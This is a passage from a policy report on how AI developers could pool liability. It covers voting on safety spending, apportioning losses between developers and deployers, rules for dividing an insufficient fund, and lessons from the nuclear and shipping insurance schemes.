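Mongin uses balls drawn from an urn to show that even unanimous probabilities can mislead. The same can happen with two safeguards. Suppose C has an accident if and only if both are broken, and each independently has a 5% chance of being broken. A inspects the first, B inspects the second, and each finds a broken safeguard. Each then reports a 5% chance of an accident, although an accident is certain. If they told each other their estimates, each would realise that the other had also found a broken safeguard, since a member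 who had found a working one would have reported zero.

*Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses a related problem called complementary ignorance, which geometric averaging can solve. If A has ruled out one of three possible causes of an accident and B has ruled out another, the geometric average puts all the probability on the third, while a linear average puts only 50% on it.

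Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single method suits every occasion. For setting premiums, it would be sensible to make members exchange their evidence first, then take a linear average of their probabilities if they still disagree. Linear averaging would lose some statistical consistency but prevent one member from vetoing a risk. Equal weights would still be hard to justify for C's risk, because C has seen evidence about its own models that A and B have not.

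### Voting on safety spending

Members also disagree about what the pool should require of them. Suppose every developer must spend the same amount on safety each year, and A wants $300m, B $150m and C $50m. If the pool averages these requests, each developer must spend about $167m. But A can get what it wants by asking for $700m, since (700 + 150 + 50) / 3 = 300.

B and C would respond by asking for less. If the rules allow requests from zero to $600m, B and C ask for nothing, A asks for $600m, and spending is $200m. Raising the limit to $900m raises spending to $300m, so whoever sets the limit largely determines the spending. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) finds the same pattern when people strategically report probabilities. The result is the median of their true views and some equally spaced fixed values, which are $200m and $400m in the spending case with a $600m limit.

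A pool could avoid this by using the median of the requests themselves, which is $150m. A gains nothing by asking for $700m, because the median would still be $150m. Asking for less than $150m would move the result further from what A wants. The same reasoning applies to C, and B already gets the $150m it wants.

This works if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each member has one ideal amount and likes an option less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. The options must also lie along one dimension, such as the amount of money. Suppose A thinks a half-funded testing centre is useless, so it prefers $300m, then $50m, then $150m. Honest voting gives A its worst result, $150m, but A can change the median to $50m by asking for that amount.

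Majority voting fails here too. Suppose B's second choice is $300m and C's is $150m. Different majorities then prefer $300m to $50m, $50m to $150m, and $150m to $300m, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes can win and members may rank them in any order, every voting rule that doesn't use chance either gives some member a reason to lie in some situation or makes one member a dictator. A pool that must also divide its budget between testing and security could take a separate median for each. Members would then have reason to be honest only if what they wanted for testing didn't depend on the result for security.

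### How many votes each member should have

The median also depends on how the pool distributes votes. In the table below, premiums are proportional to expected loss, and exposure means the share of the pool's losses that a member bears when risk tolerance determines the shares.

| Basis for votes | A | B | C | Required spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per member | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | $150m |
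| Premium | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | Deadlock between $50m and $150m |
| Exposure | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | $300m |

One vote per member is simple and protects small firms, but it lets B and C force A to accept risks that A mostly pays for. Voting by premium rewards the members who contribute most, which is reasonable when the pool is deciding how to invest its funds. But in decisions about safety, it gives the riskiest developer the most power, and C would lose votes by becoming safer because its premium would fall.

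Allocating votes by exposure gives the decision to those who pay for accidents, which seems the best principle for safety rules. But A would have a permanent majority and could impose costs on its competitors. Capping every member below half the votes would prevent this, and the pool would then choose B's $150m again. The pool would also have to define exposure carefully. If exposure meant the largest loss each developer could cause, all three would have equal votes, since each could cause a $12bn loss.

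Developers' agreement on a pool's voting rule may be spurious. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two groups with opposite aims who both support a two-thirds majority rule because each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Developers could avoid some spurious agreement by testing a proposed constitution on specific disputes before they sign it.

### Victims and other outsiders

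Even a sincere, fully informed and unanimous vote reflects only the members' interests. Suppose raising the requirement from $150m to $300m would cost the developers an extra $150m a year each, or $450m in total, and would prevent $600m of expected harm. If courts make the developers pay for only half that harm, the increase would save them only $300m, so they would reject it even though it would prevent more harm than it costs.

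The Pareto principle does not support such a decision, because the people who would be harmed have not agreed to it. Democratic sovereignty doesn't support it either, because they are subject to the decision but have no vote. Victims therefore have a strong claim to be heard on safety requirements, on how much money the pool must hold, and on any bets that could leave it unable to pay. They have a much weaker claim to be heard on how A, B and C divide a bill that the pool will certainly pay in full.

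It is less clear who should speak for future victims. Most of them don't know they will be victims, and an accident could harm people in countries with no influence over the pool. A public representative who bore none of the cost might also demand far too much spending. Suppose two representatives joined the board with one vote each and both wanted $500m. The median would rise from $150m to $300m, so A would get the amount it wanted.

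A regulator could instead set a minimum and let the members decide whether to exceed it. With a minimum of $200m, the pool would have to spend $50m more per developer than its members' median, but B and C could still block A's $300m. The minimum protects outsiders without giving them votes on the pool's internal business, provided the regulator has access to the same safety evidence as the members.

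## Responsibility: dividing a loss that several parties caused

So far, this report has assumed that a single developer causes each accident. But harm often occurs while another company is using the developer's model. A court must then divide the loss between the two companies before a pool can share the developer's part.

Suppose a hospital group uses a developer's model to plan treatment and stops having doctors check the plans. The model also has a hidden defect. Without the defect, the missing checks would have led to $3bn of harm from ordinary errors. If doctors had still checked the plans, the defect would have caused no harm, because they would have caught the bad plans. The defect and the missing checks together cause $12bn of harm.

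### Whom the victims can collect from

Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole loss from any liable party. A party that has paid more than its share can recover the excess from the others through a right called contribution. Under proportionate liability, each party owes only its own share. Channelling, or exclusive liability, directs every claim to one party. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) includes channelling among the principles that AI law might borrow from fields such as nuclear energy.

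The choice matters most when one party can't pay. Suppose the developer, A, has $40bn and the hospital group has only $2bn. Of the $12bn loss, a court assigns $4.5bn to A and $7.5bn to the hospital group.

| $bn | A finally pays | Hospital group finally pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | 4.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Joint and several liability, with contribution | 10 | 2 | 0 |
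| All claims channelled to A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| All claims channelled to the hospital group | 0 | 2 | 10 |

Joint and several liability also helps victims who might lose part of their case. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, consider a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants, with a 50% chance of winning against each. The victim expects $50 under proportionate liability. Under joint and several liability the victim expects $75 if the two chances are independent, because winning against either defendant is enough to recover the full $100. In that independent case, joint and several liability makes settlement less likely than proportionate liability would. If the two claims must succeed or fail together, it encourages settlement when litigation is cheap.

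### How the split affects care

Suppose a developer and a deployer face an expected loss of $100m a year, which they can prevent only if each spends $20m on care. If both are careless, the court charges the developer 90% of the loss and the deployer 10%. The deployer seems to have no reason to spend $20m to avoid a $10m share of the loss.

Under a negligence rule, the deployer does have a reason to take care. A careful party owes nothing, so the developer spends $20m to avoid paying $90m. The deployer would then be the only negligent party and would owe the full $100m, so it takes care too. Guttel and Leshem (2014), in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, use the same proportions to explain a result they trace to Shavell's work. However the court splits the damages, two careless parties together owe more than their care would have cost. At least one of them would therefore save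 money by being careful, which would leave the other owing all the damages.

This works only if the court sets the standard of care correctly and knows who met it. If only one party was negligent, that party must also pay for everything its negligence caused. Kornhauser and Revesz show that proportionate liability can violate this last condition. If the deployer owed only its 10% share even when the developer had been careful, it would skip the precaution and pay $10m.

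Strict liability removes the reward for being careful, because both parties pay their shares of any harm whether or not they took care. With a 90:10 split, the deployer again prefers paying $10m to taking care. The developer's precaution is useless without the deployer's, so neither takes care, and they cause $100m of harm that $40m of precautions would have prevented. An equal split would give each party a reason to take care, but only if it expected the other to do the same.

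Making shares depend on conduct doesn't solve the problem either. Kornhauser and Revesz study two firms that dump waste at one site and pay in proportion to the amount they dump. Suppose the damage, in millions of dollars, is the square of the total number of tonnes. If each firm dumps one tonne, the damage is $4m and each pays $2m. If one firm dumps another tonne, the damage rises by $5m, but that firm pays only $4m more and the other firm pays the remaining $1m. Because neither firm pays for all the damage it adds, both dump too much.

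Guttel and Leshem find that sharing strict liability can also lead parties to take too much care. In their example, two manufacturers make parts for a product that can cause $90 of harm. Each part has a two-thirds chance of being defective, which falls to one-third if its maker spends $16 on care. The makers share damages in proportion to those chances.

- If harm occurs only when both parts are defective, one maker should take care, because this cuts the expected harm from $40 to $20. But the careful maker would bear $22.67 in all, compared with $20 if both were careless, so neither takes care.
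- If one defective part is enough to cause harm, both makers take care, partly to push liability onto each other. Care and harm then cost $82 in total, compared with $80 if neither had bothered.

The distinction goes back to *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980), which separated accidents that both parties should take care to prevent from those that only one should. The hospital case is the second kind. If the doctors check every plan, the defect does no harm, so the developer's precaution adds nothing.

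Miceli and Segerson (1991), in *Joint liability in torts*, propose charging each party for all the harm it adds. The developer would pay $9bn and the hospital group $12bn, a total of $21bn for a $12bn loss. Giving everyone full incentives requires payments that exceed the loss, which is the difficulty Holmström found in teams. Cooter and Porat, in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, suggest a similar rule for factories when nobody can prove how much each one emitted. If the rule works, the factories keep to a target and pay no damages. That is less reassuring for rare catastrophes, which can happen even when everyone has been careful.

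The choice also depends on the parties' assets. Suppose the developer were C, which has $7bn, and the hospital group had nothing. Under joint and several liability, C would owe the full $12bn but could pay only $7bn, so a precaution that reduced the harm to $8bn would save it nothing. Under proportionate liability, C would owe $4.5bn, so reducing the harm would still save it money. A developer as rich as A would have a stronger incentive to reduce the harm under joint and several liability.

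### Shapley shares of causation

The $4.5bn and $7.5bn shares come from a method that Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, developed. They start with potential damage, the harm that each group of parties would have caused without the others. They then apply the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over all possible orders:

| Order | Hospital group adds, $bn | Developer adds, $bn |
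|---|---|---|
| Missing checks, then defect | 3 | 9 |
| Defect, then missing checks | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 4.5 |

In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue that no party should pay less than the harm it would have caused alone, or more than the harm it added, and that the same limits apply to groups of parties. Under these limits, the hospital group must pay between $3bn and $12bn, and the developer between nothing and $9bn. The Shapley value splits the disputed $9bn equally.

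The method extends to a chain of wrongdoers. Suppose a cloud provider ignores a request to shut the system down, and this adds another $3bn of harm. All three parties helped cause that last $3bn, so each pays $1bn of it. The hospital group then owes $8.5bn, the developer $5.5bn and the cloud provider $1bn.

Ferey and Dehez show that an English court reasoned in a similar way in *Webb v Barclays Bank*. Mrs Webb, who had a vulnerable leg after childhood polio, fell on her employer's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. The court put the harm from the fall at £53,945 and the further harm from the amputation at £112,008. The bank had to pay all of the first sum. It also had to pay 25% of the second, because its negligence had led to her needing medical treatment, and the hospital trust had to pay the other 75%.

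The unequal percentages reflected fault, which the ordinary Shapley value ignores. If the developer had hidden a known defect, a court could use the same weights and charge it $6.75bn. But by choosing other weights, the court could justify charging the developer any amount from nothing to $9bn. The theory therefore gives the court limits and a default, but does not make negligence any easier to judge.

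The calculation also doesn't account for foresight. It uses the harm that occurred, so a developer that could not have known the hospitals would drop their checks owes the same $4.5bn as one that had been warned. A court could adjust the weights or decide that the developer wasn't legally responsible.

The $3bn is harder to establish because it estimates something that never happened. If the missing checks alone would have caused $6bn instead, the developer's share falls to $3bn, so each side has good reason to hire experts to dispute the figure. Investigators could run a corrected model on the same patient records, but they would still have to guess how doctors and patients would have responded.

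Courts have made such guesses before. In the American case *Dillon*, a boy falling from a bridge grabbed exposed electric wires, which killed him. Ferey and Dehez explain that the court sharply reduced what the electric company owed because the fall would have badly injured the boy anyway.

If two separate defects could each have caused the full $12bn loss, a simple test of causation would excuse both companies, because removing only one defect would not have prevented the loss. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* describes a broader test from American legal guidance, under which an act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some group of acts sufficient for the harm. Ferey and Dehez apply the Shapley value to such cases in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*. Here each company would pay $6bn. But the earlier limits can't hold, because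 they would require each company to pay at least the $12bn it could have caused alone, which together would exceed the total loss.

Sometimes nobody knows which party caused the harm. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) finds that parties behave best when each is liable in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm. If there were a 60% chance that criminals had used A's model and a 40% chance that they had used B's, A would pay 60% of the loss.

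Even a perfectly measured Shapley share would leave incentives too weak under strict liability. Removing the defect would reduce the harm by $9bn but save the developer only $4.5bn. Restoring the checks would prevent $12bn of harm but save the hospital group only $7.5bn. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge this conflict and suggest choosing whichever division within their limits gives the best incentives.

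### Fixed shares in a network

*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) models companies linked by contracts and uses no hypothetical losses. A shock forces one company to cancel a contract, the other party to that contract must then cancel one of its own, and the disruption continues until it reaches an end customer. Everyone knows what each cancellation would cost. Each company tries to minimise what it has to pay under a liability rule that all the companies accepted beforehand.

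Suppose a cloud provider loses capacity. It can cut off a bank, which loses $2bn, and the disruption ends there. Or it can cut off an AI developer, which loses $1bn and must then cut off either an airline, which loses $4bn, or a hospital, which loses $5bn. If each company pays only for the loss it directly causes, the provider cuts off the developer and the developer cuts off the airline. The total loss is $5bn instead of $2bn.

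Gudmundsson and colleagues require a liability rule to satisfy four axioms:

1. Efficient implementation: when companies act in their own interest, the possible outcomes are exactly the paths with the lowest total loss.
2. Realised-loss dependence: payments depend only on losses that actually occur.
3. Pairwise collusion-proofness: no company can change its choice in a way that lowers the combined bill of itself and another company.
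4. Scale invariance: if every loss doubles, every payment doubles.

They prove that only fixed-weight rules satisfy all four. Company i pays

φ_i = w_i × total loss

where the weights w add up to one. The weights may depend on the shape of the network but not on the losses, and every company with a choice to make must have a positive weight. If the provider's weight is two-thirds and the developer's is one-third, the provider pays $1.33bn for cutting off the bank or $3.33bn for cutting off the developer. It chooses the bank. The developer pays $0.67bn for a disruption that never reached it.

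The proof begins with two paths that tie for the lowest total loss. The company that chooses between them must pay the same either way, or it would always avoid one of them. Every other company must also pay the same either way, or it could bribe the chooser. Payments on any path depend only on the losses that occur there, so losses elsewhere can be changed until all paths have the same total loss without affecting those payments. Gudmundsson and colleagues then compare the original path with paths that bypass particular companies, and show that moving a loss from one link to another doesn't change payments either. Payments therefore depend only on the total loss, and scale invariance makes each one a fixed fraction of it.

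This argument assumes that the disruption can bypass every company between the first one and the end customers. If every path ran through one AI model, fixed weights would still lead to the cheapest path, but other rules could also satisfy the axioms.

The theorem leaves the choice of weights open. Gudmundsson and colleagues suggest giving every possible path equal importance and dividing that importance equally among the companies on the path, excluding the end customer. The example's weights of two-thirds and one-third come from this method, which gives the Shapley value of a related game. In their simulation of a supply network, making companies pay only for direct losses raised total losses by about 50%. Of the 90 companies that could be liable, 74 did better under the fixed weights.

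But the theorem doesn't address how a pool can keep its members careful. Once a shock has happened, choosing one path over another costs a company only its share of the losses, so even a 1% share makes it prefer a $2bn disruption to a $5bn one. Precautions cost extra money, and a company with a 1% share would spend at most $10m to prevent a certain $1bn loss, although spending up to $1bn would be worthwhile for the group. Gudmundsson and colleagues' model leaves out such investments, so it doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem. Fixed shares seem useful for deciding which services to shut down during an emergency, but not for funding safety work beforehand.

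### How mock jurors divide fault

Real juries may not follow any of these formulas. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data.

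Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned some liability rules, saw how their percentages would affect payments, and answered again.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system at least once. They did so in 97 of the 389 usable answers. When they could no longer blame it, they moved some of its share to parties other than the deployer in 71 of those 97 answers (73%): to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23, and both in 17.

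The 73% figure rests on the disputable assumption that the deployer should bear all of the AI's fault. A participant who simply scaled up everyone else's share would count towards it. After allowing for such scaling, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 answers (27%). One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim and 15% to the AI, then raised the victim's share to 25%. Under a rule that reduces compensation by the victim's share of fault, that change would lower the compensation for a $100,000 injury from $90,000 to $75,000.

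The last stage tested whether people change their findings to get around rules with sharp thresholds. In some American states, victims who are at least 50% at fault recover nothing. After participants learned of such a rule, 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) when participants learned of a rule without a threshold. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together they raised the proportion of findings that favoured the victim by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

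Participants who crossed a threshold never cited the rule as their reason. One participant raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make the deployer liable for the other defendant's share. The participant based this increase on an assumption that the deployer had given assurances about data safety, which the case description had not mentioned.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability for negligent deployers and users of generative AI would protect victims without tempting many jurors to invent fault. The evidence that few jurors would be tempted is limited, because many answers were too far from a threshold for a small change to matter. The proposal also wouldn't help when the AI's share of the blame shifts to the victim. Participants answered an online survey about short written cases, whereas real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another.

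The experiment also doesn't show how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a separate deployer. Nguyen and colleagues expect such companies to settle that largely by contract.

### Developer or deployer?

American policy has not settled the question either. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks favoured holding developers financially responsible. Both argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. But legal experts told her that those laws might not be strong enough, and there are few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage. Both the developer and the user shape what a model does, so each can plausibly blame the other.

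Companies already shift much of this risk by contract. In an indemnity, one company promises to cover another's liability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, contends that frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to deployers that have little ability to test the models. An indemnity is limited by what the company giving it can pay, so even if the hospital group had promised to cover all of A's liability, A could recover no more than $2bn.

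The bill would void such promises for claims under it. It would impose strict, joint and several liability for catastrophic harm on all the frontier developers that helped build or release a model. Catastrophic harm includes at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, or more than $1bn of property damage. A developer that paid could seek contribution from other responsible developers according to how far each had caused the harm. The bill would exempt deployers, but they could still be liable under other laws.

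In the hospital case, victims could therefore collect the full $12bn from A if the harm met the bill's definition. A would have a strong incentive to remove the defect, because doing so would reduce the damages it owed by $9bn. The hospital group's incentive to restore its checks would depend on ordinary negligence law, which could work well if courts can recognise a negligent deployment and the deployer has enough money to pay damages.

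According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2026 Colorado law covers certain discrimination cases involving automated decisions and divides responsibility between developers and deployers based on their relative fault.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and imposes strict liability for products released from 9 December 2026. Two or more businesses liable under it for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. If a developer and a company that built a medical product on its model were both liable, a patient could collect full compensation from either one. The EU also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but never adopted it. Tran notes that when a company builds a medical chatbot on a foreign developer's open model, the company's liability may be fairly clear, but the developer's remains unsettled.

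## Losses larger than a member or the pool can pay

A firm can't pay more than it has, whatever share of a loss a court assigns it. Suppose C alone causes a loss of $31bn, compared with $12bn in the earlier examples. C has only $7bn, so the other $24bn is its residual liability, the part of a judgment that the liable firm can't pay. If A and B have promised to cover that amount, they need a rule for splitting it. If their money runs out too, somebody has to decide how much each victim gets.

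### Covering a member's shortfall

A and B could split the $24bn by riskiness (in proportion to their expected losses), equally, or by capacity (in proportion to the most each can pay).

| Basis, $bn | A pays | B pays | A has left | B has left | Largest loss at C before B reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiness | 8 | 16 | 32 | 4 | 37 |
| Equal | 12 | 12 | 28 | 8 | 47 |
| Capacity | 16 | 8 | 24 | 12 | 67 |

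Basing shares on riskiness is meant to encourage care, since safer members pay less. If B cut its accident rate from 2% to 1%, its bill would drop from $16bn to $12bn. But B's accident rate had nothing to do with C's accident, and paying $16bn would leave B judgment-proof, able to pay only a third of a $12bn accident of its own.

Equal shares require no estimate of anyone's risk or wealth, so members have little to dispute. They favour large firms, since a $12bn share is 30% of what A can pay and 60% of what B can. In a bigger pool they would also reward mergers, because two merged firms would pay one share instead of two.

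Splitting by capacity leaves B with exactly enough for its own $12bn accident. It is also efficient under the risk tolerances assumed earlier ($8bn for A and $4bn for B), because after the payments a dollar is worth 7.4 times its usual value to both firms. If the shares are set by riskiness instead, a dollar is worth 2.7 times its usual value to A and 55 times to B. But splitting by capacity rewards firms for looking poor. If A had handed $20bn to its shareholders before the accident, it would owe $12bn instead of $16bn. The pool would have to set minimum assets for its members, or fix their shares before they could react to the rule.

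A could object to all three rules because it can pay for a $31bn accident of its own in full, so it would be guaranteeing losses of this size for the others without ever needing the guarantee itself. A fee paid in advance would meet this objection. If C has a one in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year, the capacity rule costs A an expected $16m a year and B $8m, and C could pay them at least that much. A member's riskiness would then determine its fee, and its capacity would determine its share of the loss, much as in the efficient rule for ordinary losses.

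None of these splits makes C more careful, because it pays $7bn under all of them. A fee that tracks its risk could.

### Dividing a fund that is too small

Suppose another accident leaves patients with losses of $10bn, businesses with $20bn and power companies with $30bn. The pool's members have capped what they will pay, and the fund holds only $24bn. Economists call dividing too little money among claimants a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem, since courts must do the same when a company fails. Barry O'Neill began the modern study of the problem in 1982 with a paper on a puzzle in the Talmud, and William Thomson's surveys of 2003 and 2015 cover the many division rules that followed.

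| Rule, $bn | Patients (claim 10) | Businesses (claim 20) | Power companies (claim 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Constrained equal awards | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 7 | 17 |
| Talmud | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Random arrival | 4 | 9 | 11 |

The proportional rule pays everyone 40 cents on the dollar. Constrained equal awards gives every claimant the same amount, up to the size of their claim. Constrained equal losses subtracts the same amount from every claim, but no payment can fall below zero. Here an equal loss would be $12bn each, more than the patients' whole claim, so the patients get nothing and the other two groups lose $13bn each.

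The Talmud rule comes from two old rulings. In the first, two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The person claiming half concedes the other half, so they split only the disputed half equally. The person claiming all of it gets three-quarters, and the other gets one-quarter. The second ruling divides an estate among three widows with claims of 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is worth 100, each gets a third of it. If it is worth 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, and if it is worth 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. These three divisions seem to follow three different principles.

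Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler showed in 1985 that one rule produces all of them. It divides the money so that any two claimants split their combined share as the garment ruling would. The patients and businesses, for example, receive a combined $14.5bn. The patients claim only $10bn, so they concede the other $4.5bn to the businesses. The two groups split the disputed $10bn equally, so the patients receive $5bn and the businesses receive $9.5bn.

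The rule first halves every claim. If the half-claims total more than the fund, it divides the fund by constrained equal awards, treating the half-claims as the claims. If they total less, everyone receives half their claim, and the rule divides the rest by constrained equal losses, treating the other halves as the claims. Here the half-claims of $5bn, $10bn and $15bn total $30bn, which is more than the fund, so the patients get their full half-claim of $5bn and the other two groups share the remaining $19bn equally.

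O'Neill connected the problem to cooperative games. He took the value of a group S of claimants to be whatever remains after everyone outside it has been paid in full:

v(S) = max(0, fund − claims of everyone outside S)

The businesses and power companies together can count on $14bn, because the patients can take at most $10bn. The last row of the table shows the Shapley value of this game, which is what each claimant would receive on average if the claimants arrived in random order and each took as much of its claim as the fund could still pay. Aumann and Maschler proved that the Talmud rule is the nucleolus of the same game.

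Thomson's surveys compare such rules by their axioms. Four of these matter for a liability fund:

1. Consistency: if one group takes its award and leaves, applying the rule again to the others and the remaining money changes nothing.
2. Composition up: dividing the money in instalments gives the same result as dividing it all at once.
3. Composition down: if the fund shrinks after the administrators have promised awards, they can treat either the original claims or the promised awards as the claims and get the same result.
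4. No gain from merging or splitting: claimants can't raise their total award by combining their claims or dividing them up.

Every rule in the table is consistent except random arrival. The Talmud rule fails both composition axioms. For example, if the $24bn arrives in two equal instalments and the administrators apply the Talmud rule to each, using the claims still outstanding, the patients get $7bn instead of $5bn. Hervé Moulin proved in 2000 that, among rules that treat equal claims equally and don't depend on the currency, only the first three in the table satisfy consistency and both composition axioms.

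The fourth axiom leaves only the proportional rule, a finding that goes back to O'Neill's paper. Under constrained equal awards, the power companies could split their claim into three of $10bn each and receive $14.4bn in total instead of $8bn. Under constrained equal losses, the patients and businesses could file one joint claim for $30bn and receive $12bn instead of $7bn.

Equal awards also depend heavily on who counts as a claimant. Suppose 100,000 patients claim $100,000 each, 20,000 businesses claim $1m each, and a single power company claims $30bn. The patients would receive everything they claimed, and the power company would receive about $0.7m, the same as each business.

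The proportional rule is therefore the safest default, but it ignores need. A patient who can't pay for treatment has a stronger moral claim to be paid first than a power company does. A fund can account for need by ranking types of claim, paying the highest rank first, and dividing the money proportionally within each rank. If patients came first, they would receive their full $10bn, leaving $5.6bn for the businesses and $8.4bn for the power companies. Under the American nuclear scheme, according to the NRC, a federal judge must approve a prioritisation plan before payouts can exceed 15% of the available funds. Any such plan would also have to reserve some money for illnesses that appear years later.

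### Nuclear accidents

Several plans for AI borrow from existing schemes. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) draws on the American nuclear and terrorism programmes, and *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) draws on the shipowners' clubs. These three schemes divide their largest losses in quite different ways.

Under the nuclear scheme, which Congress created in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators owe the same assessment for every large reactor, up to about $158m, whatever its safety record. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds that a 5% surcharge could raise this to $165.9m, which would bring the total available to about $16.3bn.

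Operators owe at most $24.7m per reactor in any year, so the whole industry would contribute no more than about $2.3bn a year, and collecting $15bn would take more than six years. This limit protects operators from a ruinous bill like the one B faced under the riskiness rule, but it could make victims wait. A plan for dividing the money would also have to allow for payment in instalments.

Reactor owners accept responsibility for all nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, in return for a limit on their liability. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so a family living near a plant depends on this scheme for compensation.

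If an accident cost more than the limit, Congress would decide what to do. The Act sets out a procedure for that decision but doesn't say where the money would come from. No accident has come close to the limit. The first layer of insurance covered even the claims from Three Mile Island, the accident that produced the most, so operators have never had to pay an assessment.

Losses from a worse accident could exceed the limit, as Fukushima suggests. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that damages to the public there passed $90bn. Three reactors released radiation, so a similar accident at an American site would count as three incidents, with a combined limit of $47.8bn, a little over half the Japanese figure.

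An equal split also requires a decision about what to count. Under Price-Anderson, several small reactors at one plant can count as one reactor. A plant with six 120-megawatt units would owe up to $165.9m, or up to $995.6m if each unit counted separately. Reactors below 100 megawatts owe no assessments. They need at most $74m of insurance, and the federal government pays any damages above the required cover, up to a total of $560m. An AI pool with equal shares would have to choose whether to count companies, models or data centres, and each developer would favour whichever it had fewest of.

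### Ships

The shipowners' clubs divide their largest shared losses mainly by the size of each club's fleet. According to Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025), the clubs pay the first $100m of a loss themselves, three layers of ordinary reinsurance cover losses up to $2.35bn, and an additional contract called the collective overspill covers the next $1bn. The clubs also keep a little of the reinsured risk, retaining the first $104m of each year's claims in the main part of the lowest layer, according to London P&I's *Annual Report 2026* (2026).

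The clubs again share losses above $3.35bn. According to the American Club, each club pays in proportion to its maximum contribution, which is 2.5% of its ships' combined liability limits under a 1976 convention. Those limits rise with a ship's tonnage. Marsh's *The Pooling Agreement* puts the theoretical ceiling for a single claim at $8.9bn, although cover for oil pollution stops at $1bn.

A club's claims record therefore affects its share only between $10m and $50m. In the shared layers above that, each club's share depends on its tonnage or on legal limits based on tonnage. This seems reasonable, because a record of damaged cargo and injured crew is weak evidence about which club will have the next catastrophe.

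The upper layers had their first real test after March 2024, when the container ship Dali lost power and brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six workers. The clubs have set aside over $2.8bn for the claim, according to Rosanes, in *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory*. Container News' *Dali owners settle USD 2.25 billion Maryland claim* gives the previous record as the $1.4bn paid after the cruise ship Costa Concordia sank in 2012. Reinsurance limits were lower when the Dali hit the bridge, so a $2.8bn loss divides roughly as follows:

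| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $10m | The ship's own club | $10m |
| $10m to $100m | All the clubs | $90m |
| $100m to $2.1bn | Reinsurers, after a yearly deductible of about $100m that the clubs bear | $2bn |
| $2.1bn to $2.8bn | Overspill reinsurers | $700m |

The clubs bear at most about $200m, or 7%, of the $2.8bn now reserved for the claim. Gallagher's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026) forecasts that the claim will exceed that reserve. About $300m of overspill cover remains. If the claim grew by more than that, the clubs would have to pay the excess, and might send shipowners the first overspill call in the scheme's history.

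Reinsurance also proved less certain than the layers of cover suggest. Rosanes reports that one reinsurer at first declined to pay $180m of the overspill cover, and the clubs advanced the money until it agreed to pay. They could do so easily because they hold a combined $6.8bn of free reserves, but a new AI pool with little money would have had to bill its members at once.

The Dali's owner and operator asked a court to limit their liability to $43.7m, the estimated value of the damaged ship, under a law from 1851. Maryland settled with them for $2.25bn in May 2026. According to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026), the state examined what the companies could pay, including their insurance limits, and concluded that this was the most it could recover from them. The amount of cover can therefore influence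 the size of a settlement. If an AI pool doubled its limit, it should expect some victims to hold out for more, which would be good for them but would make past claims a poor guide to future ones.

After the accident, container ship owners with clean records also paid more, because the clubs adjust contributions to their shared reinsurance according to the claims history of each type of ship. For 2026/27 they raised container ships' contributions by 15% and cut those of dry cargo ships by 5%. At Gard's published rates, a container ship of 100,000 gross tons owes about $102,000, compared with about $58,000 for a dry cargo ship of the same size.

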